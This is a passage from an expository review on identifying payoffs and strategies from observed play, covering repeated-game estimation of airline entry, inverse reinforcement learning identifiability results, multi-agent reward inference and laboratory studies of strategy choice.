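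A different assumption leads to the opposite conclusion from the same record. Researchers who estimate dynamic games often assume Markov strategies, which depend on current conditions, such as which firms are in the market, and not on past play. Szydłowski points out that when conditions never change, this amounts to assuming that players play an equilibrium of the stage game in every round. Grim trigger is then impossible, and unbroken cooperation implies that α is at least 2. The data cannot show whether the players cooperate for the sake of the future or because they like the outcome, as the Markov assumption implies, and neither explanation allows for committed players.

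### When payoffs vary at random

Szydłowski adds a random shock to the payoffs in each round that the players see but the researcher doesn't. The exact frequency of each action then becomes informative, because a player with a higher α needs a larger unfavourable shock to choose differently. But the researcher must know the distribution of the shocks and the discount factor. Szydłowski notes that researchers commonly assume both, and that similar assumptions are needed even for a decision-maker with no opponent.

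Szydłowski's simulations show that payoffs can be much harder to infer when firms are more patient, because their choices then depend more on expectations that the researcher can't see. Two firms repeatedly decide whether to enter a market. Before a random cost, each earns α if both enter, and a lone entrant earns 2.25α. The true α is 1. With normally distributed shocks, the identified set runs from 0.95 to 1.09 when δ is 0.55, and from 0.80 to 2.03 when δ is 0.75. An appendix to the published version reports a range from 0.49 to 5.06 when δ is 0.95. Szydłowski simplifies the set of possible futures to make the computation manageable, which may widen these ranges.

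He then applies the method to American and Southwest in 244 airline markets around Dallas between 1993 and 2017. If the airlines ignore the future, the 90 per cent confidence set for the competitive effect (how one airline's presence changes the other's profit) runs from −0.20 to −0.01. With δ = 0.75, it runs from −37 to 34, so even the sign is unknown. The estimated effect of market size, which doesn't depend on what the rival does, stays between 0.34 and 0.42.

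The choice of model also changes a counterfactual prediction. The Wright Amendment restricted flights from one of Dallas's two airports until its repeal, which began in 2006. The model without a future predicts that, had the law stayed in force, the share of restricted routes served by neither airline would have been 23 to 34 percentage points higher, while the repeated-game model predicts an increase of 0 to 10 points. American was often alone on unrestricted routes but seldom on restricted ones. In the first model, the law explains this difference, but in the repeated-game model, tacit collusion can explain part of it.

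Szydłowski suggests that the data may refute the first model, because its estimate of the law's effect lies outside the range that the repeated-game model allows, even though the repeated-game model also allows players to play the one-shot equilibrium every time. This evidence depends on assuming that players in all 244 markets play the same equilibrium, which the folk theorem gives no reason to expect.

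## Theory: reward identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning

Inferring payoffs requires assumptions like Szydłowski's even when the decision-maker has no opponent. Machine-learning researchers have studied this simpler case in detail as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring the reward function (their term for payoffs) that an agent's observed behaviour serves. Their theorems show how much uncertainty about motives remains when nobody is bluffing and the analyst knows exactly how the agent behaves.

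### A Responder as a decision process

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A player whose opponent uses a fixed strategy in a repeated game faces a Markov decision process. Against tit-for-tat, for example, the state is the player's own previous move, because that determines tit-for-tat's next move.

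Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. There is always more than one, so the policy alone cannot identify the reward. For instance, if every action in every state earns the same reward, every policy is optimal.

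Suppose a Responder receives an offer of 0.10. If it accepts, it gets 0.10 and the process ends. If it refuses, it passes through a waiting state for one round, where it has nothing to decide, and then the process ends. The discount factor is 0.8. Here are two reward functions that make refusing equally valuable:

| Reward function | Reward on refusing | Reward one round later | Value of refusing |
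|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Delayed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 |

Under either reward function, the Responder refuses 0.10 and would refuse any other offer below 0.20. The immediate reward corresponds to a taste for refusing or a commitment to refuse, and the delayed reward corresponds to a reputation. The two rewards divide the value of refusing much as F and I did in Clifton's model.

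### Moving reward between the present and the future

The two reward functions are related by a general operation called potential-based shaping. Choose any number Φ(*s*) for each state *s*, and whenever the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, add

δΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to its reward. On a path through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the additions come to

δΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀) + δ[δΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + …

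The two Φ(*s*₁) terms cancel, as do those for every later state, leaving only −Φ(*s*₀). Every path from the same starting state gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

Setting Φ to −0.25 in the waiting state and 0 elsewhere turns the immediate reward into the delayed one. The reward for refusing becomes 0.20 + 0.8 × (−0.25) = 0, and the reward in the waiting state becomes 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

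Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this kind of shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* so that designers could give a learning agent extra hints without changing what it should do. According to the paper, shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only safe changes to the reward without further assumptions about the process. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result by showing that shaping is still the only safe addition when the designer has certain kinds of partial knowledge about how actions lead to states.

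When the process is fully known, many more rewards fit the observed play. A Responder that always refuses an offer of 0.10 might value refusing at 0.20 or at 50. Varying the offer would narrow the range but would not separate immediate from delayed reward.

Shaping depends on the discount factor, so changing the discount factor can distinguish the two rewards. With a discount factor of δ, refusing is worth 0.25δ under the delayed reward and 0.20 under the immediate one. These values differ at every discount factor except 0.8. However, a Responder offered 0.10 refuses under both rewards until δ falls below 0.4, when a Responder with the delayed reward starts to accept. At δ = 0, a Responder with the delayed reward accepts any positive offer.

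### An exact formula for agents that randomise

An agent that always takes its best action reveals only which action is best. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent whose choices reveal more because it maximises its expected discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, where entropy measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions. This agent takes every action some of the time. If two actions differ in total value by *d*, it chooses the better one e^(*d*/λ) times as often as the other.

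With λ = 0.1, a Responder for whom refusing an offer of 0.10 is worth 0.10 more than accepting it refuses with probability 0.73, because the odds of refusing are e¹, or about 2.7, to 1. An analyst who knows λ can infer from this frequency that refusing is worth exactly 0.20, which rules out a value of 50. But the analyst can't tell whether the 0.20 comes now or later, because the frequency is 73 per cent in either case.

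Cao and colleagues prove that this is the only kind of uncertainty left. Let π(*a* | *s*) be the observed probability of action *a* in state *s*, and *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) the probability that the action leads to state *s*′. Choose any function *v* that gives each state a number. Then exactly one reward function makes π the agent's best policy and makes *v*(*s*) the total value of being in state *s*:

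*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − δ Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states.

Counting the unknowns explains the size of this freedom. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers. That leaves *n* rewards undetermined, one for each state.

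In the example, suppose the analyst knows that accepting pays 0.10 and that the process is worth nothing once it has ended. The formula then reduces to

reward for refusing = 0.20 − 0.8 × *v*(waiting).

The Responder refuses 73 per cent of the time in each of the following four cases. If waiting is worth 0, the immediate reward for refusing is 0.20. If waiting is worth 0.125, the immediate reward is 0.10, and if waiting is worth 0.25, it is 0. If waiting is worth 1, the immediate reward is −0.60, and the Responder refuses only because of what comes next.

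Cao and colleagues call separating immediate from future rewards the fundamental challenge of IRL. They also note that many IRL methods tacitly treat the agent as myopic, which amounts to choosing a constant *v*. In this example, such a method would give an immediate reward of 0.20 for refusing, whatever the true reward is. The Markov assumption had a similar effect in repeated games, where it made unbroken cooperation look like evidence that the players like cooperating.

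### Adding a second discount factor or a second environment

The ambiguity can disappear if the analyst observes agents with the same reward under two discount factors, or in two environments where actions have different effects. A change to the reward leaves behaviour in the first environment unaltered if it can be written as *w*(*s*) − δ Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *w*(*s*′) for some function *w*. The condition for the second environment has the same form, with that environment's discount factor and transition probabilities and possibly a different *w*. A change is undetectable only if it leaves behaviour unaltered in both environments.

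Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the two expressions can be equal for every state and action only when at least one of the two functions *w* is constant. They prove that the reward is then identified up to an additive constant, which never affects behaviour.

That condition is hard to check directly. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replace it with an equivalent test on the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent equations in it. The two environments have 2*n* unknown state values between them, and the equations must determine all but one, which corresponds to adding a constant. If only the discount factor differs, a simpler test is to subtract the transition probabilities of each action from those of a reference action. The differences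 must have rank *n* − 1, which means the agent's actions must vary enough in where they lead.

The example narrowly fails this test. It has three states, so the rank must be 2, but the rank is only 1 because accepting and refusing lead to different states only when there is an offer to answer. The analyst cannot tell from play whether the Responder gets a bonus just for receiving an offer, whatever it then does, because such a bonus would not affect its choices. She can rule the bonus out if she knows that accepting pays 0.10 in total.

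Given that knowledge, two discount factors are enough. Let *x* be the immediate reward for refusing and *y* the reward one round later, so refusing is worth *x* + δ*y*. The table shows how often the Responder refuses an offer of 0.10.

| Discount factor | *x* = 0.20, *y* = 0 | *x* = 0.10, *y* = 0.125 | *x* = 0, *y* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.4 | 73% | 62% | 50% |
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 27% |

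If the Responder refuses 62 per cent of the time at a discount factor of 0.4, refusing is worth 0.15. Since it was worth 0.20 at a discount factor of 0.8, *y* must be 0.05/0.4 = 0.125 and *x* must be 0.10.

The two discount factors need to be far apart. About 40 decisions at δ = 0.4 would on average shift the odds between the first and last columns by a factor of 100. At δ = 0.79, the two refusal rates differ by only half a percentage point, so the same shift would take about 75,000 decisions. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policy can become large errors in the reward if the equations are nearly redundant. Rolland and colleagues give a margin by which estimated transition probabilities must pass the test before an analyst can trust the result.

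In simulations, the test is often easy to pass. Rolland and colleagues placed agents on a grid of 100 squares, where a move sometimes sent the agent to a random neighbouring square. They could recover the reward, up to a constant, by changing how often this happened or by changing only the discount factor.

Cao and colleagues, extending a result by Kim and colleagues, show that observing one agent in one environment may be enough to identify the reward, without a second environment, if the process stops at a known time and the analyst knows the value of the final state. The agent's actions must also be varied enough to take it through all the states in different ways. Nothing follows the last period, so the agent's choices there reveal the immediate rewards. The analyst can then use earlier periods to work out the rest.

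This relies on the reward being the same in every period. If the reward can change over time, the formula again contains an arbitrary function, and the observer can learn nothing about earlier motives from the ending. The announced last round of the observer's game would be evidence of this kind if her opponent's tastes stayed the same after the announcement. Experiments that vary the horizon require the same assumption.

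### When prediction does not need the reward

Some rewards cannot be identified however many environments the analyst observes. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state changes independently of what the agent does. For example, a farmer might enjoy sunny days, but her choices don't reveal this because they don't affect the weather. Similarly, a player's choice in a one-shot game doesn't reveal how much she values her partner's cooperation, because it can't affect what the partner does.

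We can forecast the farmer's planting without knowing how much she likes sunshine. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask when the data are good enough to predict behaviour in a new environment even though the reward remains unknown. They find that this is possible if and only if observing an agent in the new environment would not narrow the set of possible rewards further. If it would, two rewards that fit all the old data lead to different behaviour there.

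Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid with wind, which pushes the agent one square in a random direction. The wind makes the reward unidentifiable, yet after observing four agents under different wind patterns, they could predict behaviour under any other pattern. In a model of a firm that invests while its productivity fluctuates, the equations had rank 552, below the 799 needed for full identification. Data from two firms with mild fluctuations, of size 0.02 and 0.04, were still enough to determine what a firm would do when the fluctuations were 0.6. They could also recover the firm's reward exactly by assuming that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), but this result depends on that assumption being correct.

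They also show that behaviour at two discount factors is enough to predict behaviour at any third one between 0 and 1 if some action commutes with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after another action leads to the same states with the same probabilities. The Responder's actions satisfy this condition because the process has ended after two steps, whatever the order of the actions. In the example, the prediction is possible because *x* and *y* determine the refusal rate at every discount factor.

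*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) applies the same reasoning to other kinds of data and other uses of the learned reward. For each kind of data, it works out which changes to the reward would leave the data the same, and for each use, which changes would leave the result the same. The data are sufficient for a use if every change in the first set is also in the second. By this standard, most kinds of data are sufficient for finding the best policy in the environment where the analyst collected them.

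Rewards inferred from observed play are often not good enough for predicting play in a changed environment. Skalse and colleagues allow the reward to depend on which state follows an action, which creates a new ambiguity. Suppose that after a refusal the next Proposer is equally likely to be generous or mean, and that the Responder's reward for refusing averages 0.20. One Responder might get 0.20 either way, a second might get 0.40 when the next Proposer is generous and nothing when it is mean, and a third might get the reverse. All three behave identically. If the next Proposer is instead generous 90 per cent of the time, refusing is worth 0.20 to the first Responder, 0.36 to the second and 0.04 to the third, so the third should now accept an offer of 0.10.

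Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's transition probabilities have changed, a reward that fits all the old data can imply any average reward at all for that action. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the next state, which neither Cao and colleagues nor Rolland and colleagues do. Whether a forecast transfers can therefore depend on a modelling choice that cannot be checked against the old data.

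A common method in reward learning is to show a person two sequences of behaviour and ask which is better. The answers can reveal information about the reward that observed play doesn't. If the Responder compares complete sequences, each running from an offer to the end, its answers can't separate the immediate reward from the delayed one, since refusing is worth 0.20 in total under both. Comparing fragments can separate them. A fragment containing only the refusal is worth 0.20 under the immediate reward and 0 under the delayed one, so the Responder prefers it to an acceptance worth 0.10 only under the immediate reward. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward for every transition that can occur, as long as the errors follow a known pattern. They assume the answers are sincere, but a Responder who wanted a reputation for disliking low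 offers would have a reason to lie.

### Reward and planning procedure together

All these theorems assume that the analyst knows how the agent turns rewards into actions, either by taking the best action or by randomising in a known way. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, a procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. People have biases and limited foresight, so the analyst has to infer the planner too.

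Without restrictions on the planner, behaviour gives no information about the reward, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. For example, the planner may ignore the reward and always output the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann list three planner-reward pairs that fit any deterministic policy. They don't discuss types of opponent, but the pairs correspond closely to types that game theorists use, as the last column shows.

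| Planner | Reward function | Corresponding opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows the observed policy | Zero everywhere | Committed type |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | Player with an intrinsic preference |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | Player who always does what it likes least |

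The reward in the second row is the one that Mailath and Samuelson used to represent a commitment as a preference.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out such explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the policy can be converted into the policy by a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The pairs in the table contain little more than the policy, so they are close to this minimum. A realistic account of a person, which separately describes what they want and how they fall short of getting it, is probably longer.

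Simplicity also can't determine the direction of the agent's preferences. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise instead of maximise leaves the policy unchanged and adds only a few characters to the program. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that one could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. They claim only that their conclusions hold for reasonable languages, but "reasonable" has no settled definition.

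Unlike the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues studied, this one can remain after any number of new environments. Suppose the observer's opponent defects as soon as the organiser announces the last round. The opponent might have been protecting a reputation, as the observer would naturally conclude, or it might have been committed all along to cooperating until somebody announced a last round. That second plan takes only a few more words to describe than always-cooperate.

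The result is less of a problem for the observer than for a machine that is supposed to serve human wishes. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the machine already knows the human's whole policy and can predict every action, but it may pursue the wrong reward on the human's behalf. They cite a proof that, whatever the machine does, some reward function would make its loss at least half of the worst possible. The observer only wants to predict what her opponent will do, so she can ignore differences between models that make the same prediction. But to give the reputation model more or less weight, she must make an assumption about how opponents plan. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone cannot supply them.

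### Where the comparison with repeated games breaks down

The theorems of single-agent IRL give the analyst advantages that the observer of a repeated game lacks.

| | Single-agent IRL | Observing an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour observed | Usually the whole policy | One path of play |
| What the agent expects to follow its action | Known transition probabilities | The opponent's beliefs about other players |
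| Discount factor | Known | Often unknown |
| Effect of being watched | None | The opponent may act to influence the inference |
| When several solutions exist | All are worth the same to the agent | Equilibria can give very different payoffs |

Cao and colleagues can assume a known policy because their agents randomise. Over a long enough record, an agent that takes every action now and then will visit every state it can reach. An agent that never randomises is much less informative. Skalse and colleagues show that if such an agent behaves optimally, the rewards in states it never visits are almost unrestricted, except that they must be low enough that the agent would not have gone there. The observer's record is even less complete, because even an opponent that randomises cannot show her how it responds to a defection until she defects.

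An analyst can estimate transition probabilities by counting what followed each action. But an opponent in a game acts on its beliefs about what will follow, and those beliefs may be wrong. Suppose the Responder refuses an offer because it expects better offers later, but later Proposers never hear of the refusal. An analyst who counted what followed would find that refusing brought no future benefit and conclude that the Responder enjoyed refusing. To infer the Responder's reward correctly, the analyst needs to know its beliefs, which are part of what she is trying to learn.

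The IRL agent also has no stake in what the analyst concludes, so it would act the same way if nobody were recording. Because a reputation-builder does have a stake, changing the discount factor, which is IRL's best remedy, works only if the opponent believes in the change. A one-off test of Clifton's Responder has the same difficulty.

Even when players respond honestly to a new discount factor δ, their behavior can mislead an observer because they may have switched to another equilibrium. Suppose two players cooperate when δ is 0.5 and defect when it is 0.3. If each were a single agent in a fixed environment, the change would prove that future rewards had supported the cooperation. But suppose each player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, and prefers to defect against a defector. Their cooperation then doesn't depend on future rewards at either discount factor, and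 they may have stopped cooperating at 0.3 only because each began to expect the other to defect.

### Inferring rewards from several agents

An analyst can apply single-agent IRL to a game by treating the other players' observed strategies as part of each player's environment. Each player then faces an ordinary decision process, and the analyst can look for rewards that make that player's policy a best response. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) examines what this method can recover from a single Nash equilibrium.

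Their example is a stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. They do best if both hunt stag, but if one expects the other to hunt hare, it should hunt hare as well, so there are two equilibria without randomisation. Suppose the analyst sees both hunting stag. She learns that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. She learns nothing about what either would get if the other hunted hare. Freihaut and Ramponi give two sets of payoffs that fit what she saw:

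| Outcome | First recovered game | Second recovered game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 stag, player 2 hare | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Player 1 hare, player 2 stag | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hare | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the first game, stag is better whatever the other hunter does, so hunting it carries no risk, and the equilibrium in which both hunt hare disappears. In the second, that equilibrium also disappears, and there are two new ones in which one player hunts stag and the other hare. An analyst who used either game to predict play under new rules could make serious errors. Single-agent IRL also admits useless rewards, such as constant ones, but Freihaut and Ramponi argue that they do less harm there, because all the optimal policies for a given reward are equally good for the agent. In a game, the wrong rewards can create strategic situations that the real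 players never faced.

An analyst who treated the observer's fifty rounds as fifty separate equilibria of a one-shot game would also have no idea what either player gets when the other defects.

Freihaut and Ramponi propose entropy-regularised games as a remedy. When players randomise over all their actions, the data cover every outcome, and an observer can infer from the action frequencies how much better one action is than another. They also say that regularisation makes the equilibrium unique, but this is true only if players randomise enough. Suppose two players each get 2 if they choose the same of two actions and 0 otherwise. With regularisation strength λ = 2, the only equilibrium is for both to choose each action half the time. With λ = 0.5, there are also equilibria in which both choose the same action about 98 per cent of the time. Nearly rational players can therefore still be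 at any of several equilibria, and the choice of equilibrium matters most for them.

The amount of data needed is another obstacle. Freihaut and Ramponi's upper bound on the number of samples grows with the product of the number of actions available to each player. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions in every state, compared with two for a single agent.

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, derive an exact condition for identifying rewards in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Regularised zero-sum games have a single equilibrium. If one player has *m* actions and the other has *n*, the observed action frequencies give *m* + *n* − 2 equations for the *mn* unknown entries in the payoff table. With ten actions each, that is 18 equations for 100 unknowns.

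To reduce the number of unknowns, Liao and colleagues assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of *d* known features of the outcome, with unknown weights. The weights are then unique if and only if the equations have rank *d*. This requires at least *d* equations, but that many may not be enough, because the rank also depends on the equilibrium the players reach.

Matching pennies shows how the condition can fail with a single unknown. The matcher wins an amount θ when the coins agree and loses θ when they differ, and the analyst knows everything about these payoffs except the value of θ. Both players choose heads half the time whatever the stake, so the analyst cannot infer θ from the frequencies, and the rank is 0 when it should be 1. If two heads win the matcher 2θ instead of θ, the players no longer choose evenly. The analyst can then infer θ from how far they depart from even choice,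 provided that the analyst knows how strongly randomness affects their choices.

Liao and colleagues extend their method to zero-sum games with changing states. The method does not cover the observer's prisoner's dilemma, because both players in that game gain by cooperating. In a two-player zero-sum game, neither player gains by rewarding the other's restraint, so the motive that the observer most needs to identify does not arise.

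## Recorded play: estimating which strategies people and language models use

In laboratory experiments, people play repeated games with many partners, some of whom defect. The records therefore contain responses to defection, which the observer's fifty rounds lack. Economists have used such records to estimate which strategies people follow, and researchers are now collecting similar records from language models.

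### From a record to a likelihood

To estimate a player's strategy, the analyst lists some candidates and assumes an error rate, which is the probability that the player does the opposite of what its strategy prescribes. She then works out how probable the player's actual moves are under each candidate. Suppose her candidates are tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and she has this eight-round record:

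| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's move | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | C |
| Tit-for-tat prescribes | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | D |
| Grim trigger prescribes | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| Player's move | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | C |

The player departs from tit-for-tat once, in round eight, and from grim trigger four times. With an error rate of 0.1, the moves have probability 0.9⁷ × 0.1 ≈ 0.048 under tit-for-tat and 0.9⁴ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.000066 under grim trigger. The moves are therefore 729 times as likely under tit-for-tat, a factor of 9 for each of the three extra errors under grim trigger.

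That figure depends heavily on the assumed error rate. If the analyst gives each candidate the rate that best fits the record (1/8 for tit-for-tat, 1/2 for grim trigger), the odds fall to about 13 to 1. But a player who errs half the time is choosing at random, so grim trigger at that rate explains nothing about the record. The analyst can avoid this by using one error rate for all the candidates.

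For a group of players, the analyst also estimates the share who use each candidate strategy. The probability of one player's record is the average of its probabilities under each strategy, weighted by the strategies' shares. The analyst picks the shares that make the whole set of records most probable. Economists call this strategy frequency estimation. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) traces it to papers by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) and Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012).

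The method can give an answer that looks precise but rests on very little evidence. Suppose ten of twenty players always defect, and the other ten always cooperate with partners who also always cooperate. The method assigns half the group to always-defect, but any division of the other half among always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger fits equally well. Suppose instead that one of the ten cooperators meets a partner who defects twice, and responds both times as tit-for-tat would. The best-fitting mix then assigns all ten to tit-for-tat, because it fits that player's record best and fits the other nine as well as any alternative. If the analyst checked the estimate by repeatedly drawing twenty players at random from her data, with replacement, more than a third of the draws would leave out that player.

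*Playing Against the Machine* applies the method to people facing an AI opponent. When people could communicate with it only before play, an estimated 55.6 per cent used grim trigger. With repeated communication, grim trigger's share was 43.2 percentage points lower and always-cooperate reached 40.1 per cent. Communication may have made people more forgiving. But if it also made defections rarer, fewer records would distinguish the two strategies, and the estimated shares would depend on those few.

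### What experiments with people have found

Engle-Warnick and Slonim (2006), in *Inferring repeated-game strategies from actions*, studied a trust game between a sender and a receiver. Each round, the sender either keeps 40 cents, and both players get 40 cents, or sends the money to the receiver. The receiver can then keep everything, getting 120 cents and leaving the sender with nothing, or return enough to give each player 60 cents. A receiver who expects the sender never to send money again after a round with no return should return the money if the chance of another round is at least (120 − 60)/(120 − 40) = 0.75.

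Engle-Warnick and Slonim set that chance at 0.8. Their 56 subjects played twenty of these open-ended games, changing partners each time, and then twenty games of exactly five rounds. They searched for a small set of finite automata that reproduced most of the recorded play, applying a fixed penalty for each automaton added to the set.

The strategies inferred from the open-ended games were trigger strategies, which punish a partner for failing to cooperate and are consistent with equilibrium. Those inferred from the five-round games stopped cooperating near the end, and did so earlier as subjects gained experience. Almost every inferred strategy was a best response to some strategy inferred for the other role. One would expect these results from players who care about future rounds, but the five-round games always came second, so experience may account for part of the difference between the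 two kinds of game.

*The Ghost in the Machine* (Engle-Warnick, McCausland and Miller, 2004) also models players in the prisoner's dilemma as automata, but lets each state cooperate with some probability instead of always or never. It uses Bayes' rule to infer the number of automata, their states and the connections between them. The paper first tests this method on artificial data from eight players, four using a noisy grim trigger and four a noisy tit-for-tat. Their partners chose more or less at random, so the records contained plenty of defections. With the number of types fixed at two, the method sorted all eight players correctly. When it also had to infer the number of types, it assigned a probability of 0.77 to three.

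They then analysed one session of a real experiment, with eight subjects. Assuming there were two types of player, they estimated that five subjects used a three-state machine. It starts in a cautious state, where it cooperates 42 per cent of the time. If the partner cooperates, it moves to a state where it cooperates 95 per cent of the time, and if the partner defects, to one where it cooperates 3 per cent of the time. It usually returns to the cautious state before switching between the other two. The other three subjects used something close to a tit-for-tat that opens with defection.

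Even these descriptions don't fully specify either machine's connections. For the second machine, sixteen sets of connections fit almost equally well, with probabilities between 0.030 and 0.033. They include tit-for-tat's connections but not grim trigger's. For the first machine, the nine best sets differ only in what happens after it cooperates in its defecting state or defects in its cooperative state, and it hardly ever does either.

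Engle-Warnick and colleagues point out that the punishments they inferred are too mild to support cooperation in equilibrium. Exact tit-for-tat illustrates the problem. Each round, a player earned 90 from mutual cooperation, 180 from exploiting a cooperator, 0 from being exploited and 60 from mutual defection, and the game continued with probability 0.8. Steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner is worth 90/0.2 = 450, but alternating between defection and cooperation is worth 180/(1 − 0.8²) = 500. Against grim trigger, defecting is worth 180 + 60 × 4 = 420, which is less than cooperating. So subjects who cooperated with mild punishers either misjudged how severely they would be punished or had some other reason to cooperate. With only eight subjects, this evidence is no more than suggestive.

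Another approach is to ask subjects for their strategies directly. Dal Bó and Fréchette did this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and most answers were one of three simple strategies: always-defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. They then estimated strategies from the same subjects' round-by-round choices and recovered the stated ones fairly well, but only under certain conditions. Stated strategies have the advantage of covering histories that never occur in play. Engle-Warnick and Slonim preferred not to ask, because asking makes subjects think about every contingency, which they might not otherwise do.

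### How the candidates and the penalty break ties

Always-cooperate fits the eight-round record exactly as well as tit-for-tat. Each strategy requires one error by the player, in round eight for tit-for-tat (a cooperation) and in round four for always-cooperate (a defection). The record looked like strong evidence for tit-for-tat, at odds of 729 to 1, because the analyst had compared it with only one other candidate. When always-cooperate is added to the list, it ties with tit-for-tat.

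Leaving out a candidate strategy can also mislead researchers with much larger samples. Kleiman-Weiner, Tenenbaum and Zhou (2018), in *Non-parametric Bayesian inference of strategies in repeated games*, recount that Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 study attributed more than 80 per cent of play to tit-for-tat and always-defect. Breitmoser later found that semi-grim, a strategy missing from the 2011 study's list, explained the data better. In the version Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe, semi-grim cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection, and cooperates with probability 0.4 when the two players' last moves differed.

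A longer list of strategies creates more ties, which analysts usually break in favour of simpler strategies. The prior that Engle-Warnick, McCausland and Miller used gives equal probability to the groups of machines with one, two and three states. A one-state machine can be connected in only one way, but a two-state machine can be connected in 240. Before seeing any data, the analyst therefore considers a one-state machine, such as always-cooperate, 240 times as likely as a two-state machine with tit-for-tat's connections. Mutual cooperation leaves those odds unchanged, however long it lasts. With an error rate of 0.1, each retaliation that tit-for-tat predicts multiplies the odds in its favour by 9, so three would make it the more likely of the two. The prior doesn't help distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, since both have two states.

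Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues do without a maximum number of states. Their prior covers every finite-state strategy, and it favours small machines by making connections that a machine has already used more likely to recur. Suppose the machine has left state *l* *n* times after a particular move by its partner, and went to state *k* on *n*ₖ of those occasions. Next time, it goes to *k* with probability

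(*n*ₖ + αβₖ)/(*n* + α),

where βₖ measures how often the whole machine tends to enter state *k*, and α sets how much weight this general tendency gets. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set α at 0.5. If βₖ is 0.8 and all ten earlier exits led to *k*, the eleventh does so with probability 0.99. The remaining 0.01 covers all other states, including ones the machine has never used, so the analyst can add states when the data call for them.

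In tests on simulated players using four known strategies against random opponents, the method often predicted the next move well before it had identified the strategy. This happened because many machines fit a short record and predict the same next move. When 20 per cent of the observations were corrupted, the method inferred machines with more states than the true ones.

They also applied it to 41 pairs from the 2011 experiment who had played at least ten rounds. Always-defect was the most common strategy when mutual cooperation paid little, and always-cooperate became more common as it paid more. Tit-for-tat was rare, although the original analysis had found a great deal of it in the same experiment. The choice of long games may explain part of the difference, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues attribute the rarity to their prior, which favors simpler strategies, and to the many pairs who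 cooperated or defected in every round. When both players always cooperated, their play doesn't show whether either would have retaliated, so that inference depends on the prior.

In one unusually long game of 23 rounds, most of the probability went to machines with three or more states. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that people's strategies are more complex than theory assumes. But human errors could also inflate the estimated number of states, as artificial noise did in their simulations.

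They also acknowledge that counting states ignores how well a strategy performs. If a player cooperates in four rounds while its partner plays C, C, C, D, both always-cooperate and tit-for-two-tats fit the player's moves. They find tit-for-two-tats more plausible because it is harder to exploit, and propose priors that depend on payoffs. Such a prior might well improve predictions, but it would assume that players choose strategies for their payoffs, so an analyst could not use the result as evidence on whether they do.

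### What people infer from the same records

Cusson and Engle-Warnick (2013), in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, asked 46 people to do the analyst's task. Each saw nine ten-round histories and, for each one, drew a machine with at most five states that they thought had produced one player's moves. When only one of the familiar strategies fit a history, many people drew it: 40 for always-cooperate, 39 for always-defect and 23 for tit-for-tat.

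Three of the histories fit more than one of these strategies perfectly. The counts below leave out people who drew something else. A counting strategy cooperates for a fixed number of rounds and then defects, whatever the partner does.

| Strategies that fit | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger, counting | 23 | – | 4 |
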